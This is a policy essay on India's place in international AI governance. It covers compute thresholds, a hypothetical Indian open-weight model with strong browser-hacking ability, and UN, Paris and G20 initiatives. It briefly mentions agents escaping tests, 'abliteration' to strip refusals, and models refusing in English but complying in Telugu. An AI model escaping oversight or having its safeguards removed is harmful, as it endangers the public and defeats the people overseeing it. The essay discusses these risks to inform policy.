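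### Which decisions stay at home

The two positions conflict less when applied to particular decisions. The table sorts some common decisions by where most of their effects occur.

| Decision | Where most effects fall | What the Frontier AI call would change |
|---|---|---|
| Which languages and records to train a model on | At home | Nothing |
| Whether to use AI in schools, courts or welfare offices | At home | Little, beyond respect for international law |
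| Which foreign models to buy, adapt or ban | At home, with some loss to suppliers | Nothing |
| Whether to release a mid-sized model well behind the frontier | Mostly at home | Nothing, as long as the model stays below the threshold |
| Whether to release a highly capable model | In many countries | Tests and outside evaluation, and perhaps a meeting of states |
| Whether to test powerful agents on computers connected to the internet | In many countries if the agents escape | Reports of serious incidents |

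Nearly everything India has done under its AI mission falls in the first four rows. The right Jaishankar described can therefore cover most of what a government wants from a national ecosystem without conflicting with the call.

Effects at home can still be terrible, as they were for the families in Telangana who lost their food rations. The distinction determines only whether other countries have a claim to be consulted, not whether the government has decided well or whether its citizens have a right to object.

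Some effects are also hard to classify as domestic or international. A national model that produces propaganda in Bengali affects Bangladesh as well as India. A government could describe political criticism from abroad as a cross-border harm and demand that foreign developers suppress it. An international institution would be wise to start with dangers that governments already recognise, such as attacks on computer networks and help with biological weapons.

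The signatories offer less to a country that interprets the right Jaishankar asserted in its stronger sense, as a claim on other countries' chips and models. They want better oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". A country can get those benefits from a foreign chatbot, so this clause does not protect its ability to build its own AI. The only capacity the signatories promise to spread is scientific expertise and evaluation.

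### A national model that crosses a threshold

Suppose that in 2028 an Indian consortium trains an open-weight model for the country's 22 listed languages and for writing software. Before release, evaluators test it on the 41 browser flaws that British and American testers used on Kimi K3. The Indian model gains full control of the browser 20 times, about as often as the best closed models did in 2026. Suppose also that states have agreed to meet whenever a model succeeds more than ten times on this test.

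If the consortium publishes the weights, it cannot take them back. Users can strip out the model's safeguards, for example by "abliteration", which removes the internal pattern associated with refusing requests. Attackers in any country could then run the model on their own machines without anyone monitoring their use. The decision to publish therefore belongs in the fifth row of the table, even though an Indian public body made the model for Indian users.

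The consortium could delay public release of the model's hacking ability and still offer its other uses. It could run the full model on Indian servers, check who uses it and block attacks. It could also give software companies early access so they can fix flaws, and publish a version without the hacking ability. A farmer who asks about a crop disease in Marathi would get the same help. India would still have AI in its own languages and control over its data and public services, and would give up only the freedom to publish this model immediately.

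Other developing countries would lose more. A Kenyan university that had planned to download the full model would have to use India's servers, leaving it dependent on a foreign supplier, which Jaishankar wants countries to avoid. The weaker version would meet many of its needs, but perhaps not those of its security researchers.

Fairness is also a problem, because an American company could be selling the same hacking ability through a closed service while the Indian consortium had to hold back its weights. The closed service is easier to monitor and withdraw, which is a safety reason for treating the two differently, but doing so would still favour the companies already in the lead. States could reduce the unfairness by making closed developers give vetted defenders in every region access to their models. They could also end the restriction once equally capable weights are public, since holding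 back the Indian model would then achieve very little.

Such a rule can probably do no more than delay the spread of an ability. If training methods keep improving at the recent rate, an ability that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take 7 × 10^23, the size of Sarvam's largest training run, in about two and a half years. Many countries could then build a model with that ability, and a threshold based on compute would miss it, so evaluators would have to measure what the model can do. Even a one-year delay could give companies time to repair their software.

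National choice and international control can coexist if governments accept that the right to build a model does not include a right to publish it regardless of the danger. Jaishankar neither claimed nor ruled out such a right to publish.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

India already takes part in two UN bodies that could discuss these questions. Both come from the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that world leaders adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In August 2025 the General Assembly settled how the bodies would work.

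The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI and writes a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel cannot inspect a data centre, order a test or demand a company's records.

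The Secretary-General proposed the panel's members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. They include Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning who has long warned that people could lose control of AI. The panel has broad support among UN members, but the United States, which has the leading developers, opposed it even though it has no power over them.

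The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments in which companies, researchers and civil society also take part. At its launch in September 2025, the United Arab Emirates described it as the first fully inclusive multilateral process on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Aljundi's *UAE champions responsible, inclusive AI governance*. The General Assembly scheduled one session for Geneva in July 2026 and another for New York in 2027. Each ends with a summary by the co-chairs instead of a negotiated agreement, so neither can produce binding rules.

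For the 2027 session, the Permanent Mission of India to the UN plans to advocate transparency, equity and inclusivity, with the aim of "democratising AI resources for the benefit of all". These aims concern access, not testing or thresholds. India also wants member states to have primacy, which is a better fit for an institution that convenes governments than for one that lets experts decide.

India could combine the two agendas by supporting common tests for frontier models and asking in return for money to train evaluators in developing countries, access to test results, and a say in where the thresholds are set. The Dialogue has no power to settle such a bargain, but unlike the smaller groups, it includes every country. The panel could report which abilities are dangerous enough to justify a threshold. Governments would probably find it easier to accept a limit from 40 scientists of many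 nationalities than from an American or British institute.

### The Paris commitments

French President Emmanuel Macron took up several of the call's demands at a meeting on 9 November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the meeting as a continuation of earlier efforts, including the Frontier AI call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

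The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository, which could help India's small AI Safety Institute. Governments recognised the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including when it crosses borders. They also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to tell outsiders that a developer has hidden a bad result.

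The companies promised mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. That wording would cover an incident like the one in July, but not an open-weight model that someone else has downloaded. The companies acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models and the importance of preserving the benefits for research, but they set no rule for when to withhold a model.

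The Paris Call leaves room for national choice, because developers must meet safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. India could sign and still write its own standards, but another government could write very lax ones. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

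The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) does not name India among the participants, and it is unclear whether Macron invited India. The meeting followed up on talks at the G7 summit in Evian in June, where Modi addressed a session on the safe and rapid rollout of AI, according to IANS's *G7 Summit* (2026).

Macron would be a natural partner for India on this subject. Days before the summit, and two days after the American order against foreign users, he warned of a temptation to close AI models and make them "a power tool". Paris Guardian's *Shared ambition of reliable, open, safe AI* (2026) reports that he said India and France believed in open models. France's later support for the Frontier AI call suggests that a government can defend open models and still want the most dangerous ones tested.

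### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

India will find it harder to stay out of the next negotiation. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" agreed by the G20, a group of large economies that includes India, the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

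Burnham acted after a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's leaders wrote that nobody knows how to ensure a model consistently does what its developers intend. If they are right, a country cannot avoid this problem by training its own model. India's developers would face it too once their systems became capable enough.

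*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) says that Britain takes over the G20 presidency in December 2026 and will host the summit in Manchester in November 2027. That gives governments less than a year to agree, and developers will probably release several new generations of models in that time.

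The first task will be to agree on technical standards, according to a Politico analysis that Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) summarises. Britain will have to overcome American reservations and accommodate Chinese ambitions. The standards may matter a lot, because whoever chooses the tests decides which abilities count as dangerous, which languages evaluators use and how much a small developer must spend to comply. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Telugu, so India has a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to want its languages in the tests.

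The British announcement does not mention India, and India has not publicly committed to the compact. But the G20 normally works by consensus, so India can hold out for changes, which it could not do in Paris. India also has a record of widening the group, since the African Union became a member under India's presidency in 2023.

Burnham has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. If India accepted, its own institute could learn to run the tests and then train evaluators from Kenya or Sri Lanka. The British institute plans to publish details of its proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and India will have more influence over them while they are still in draft.
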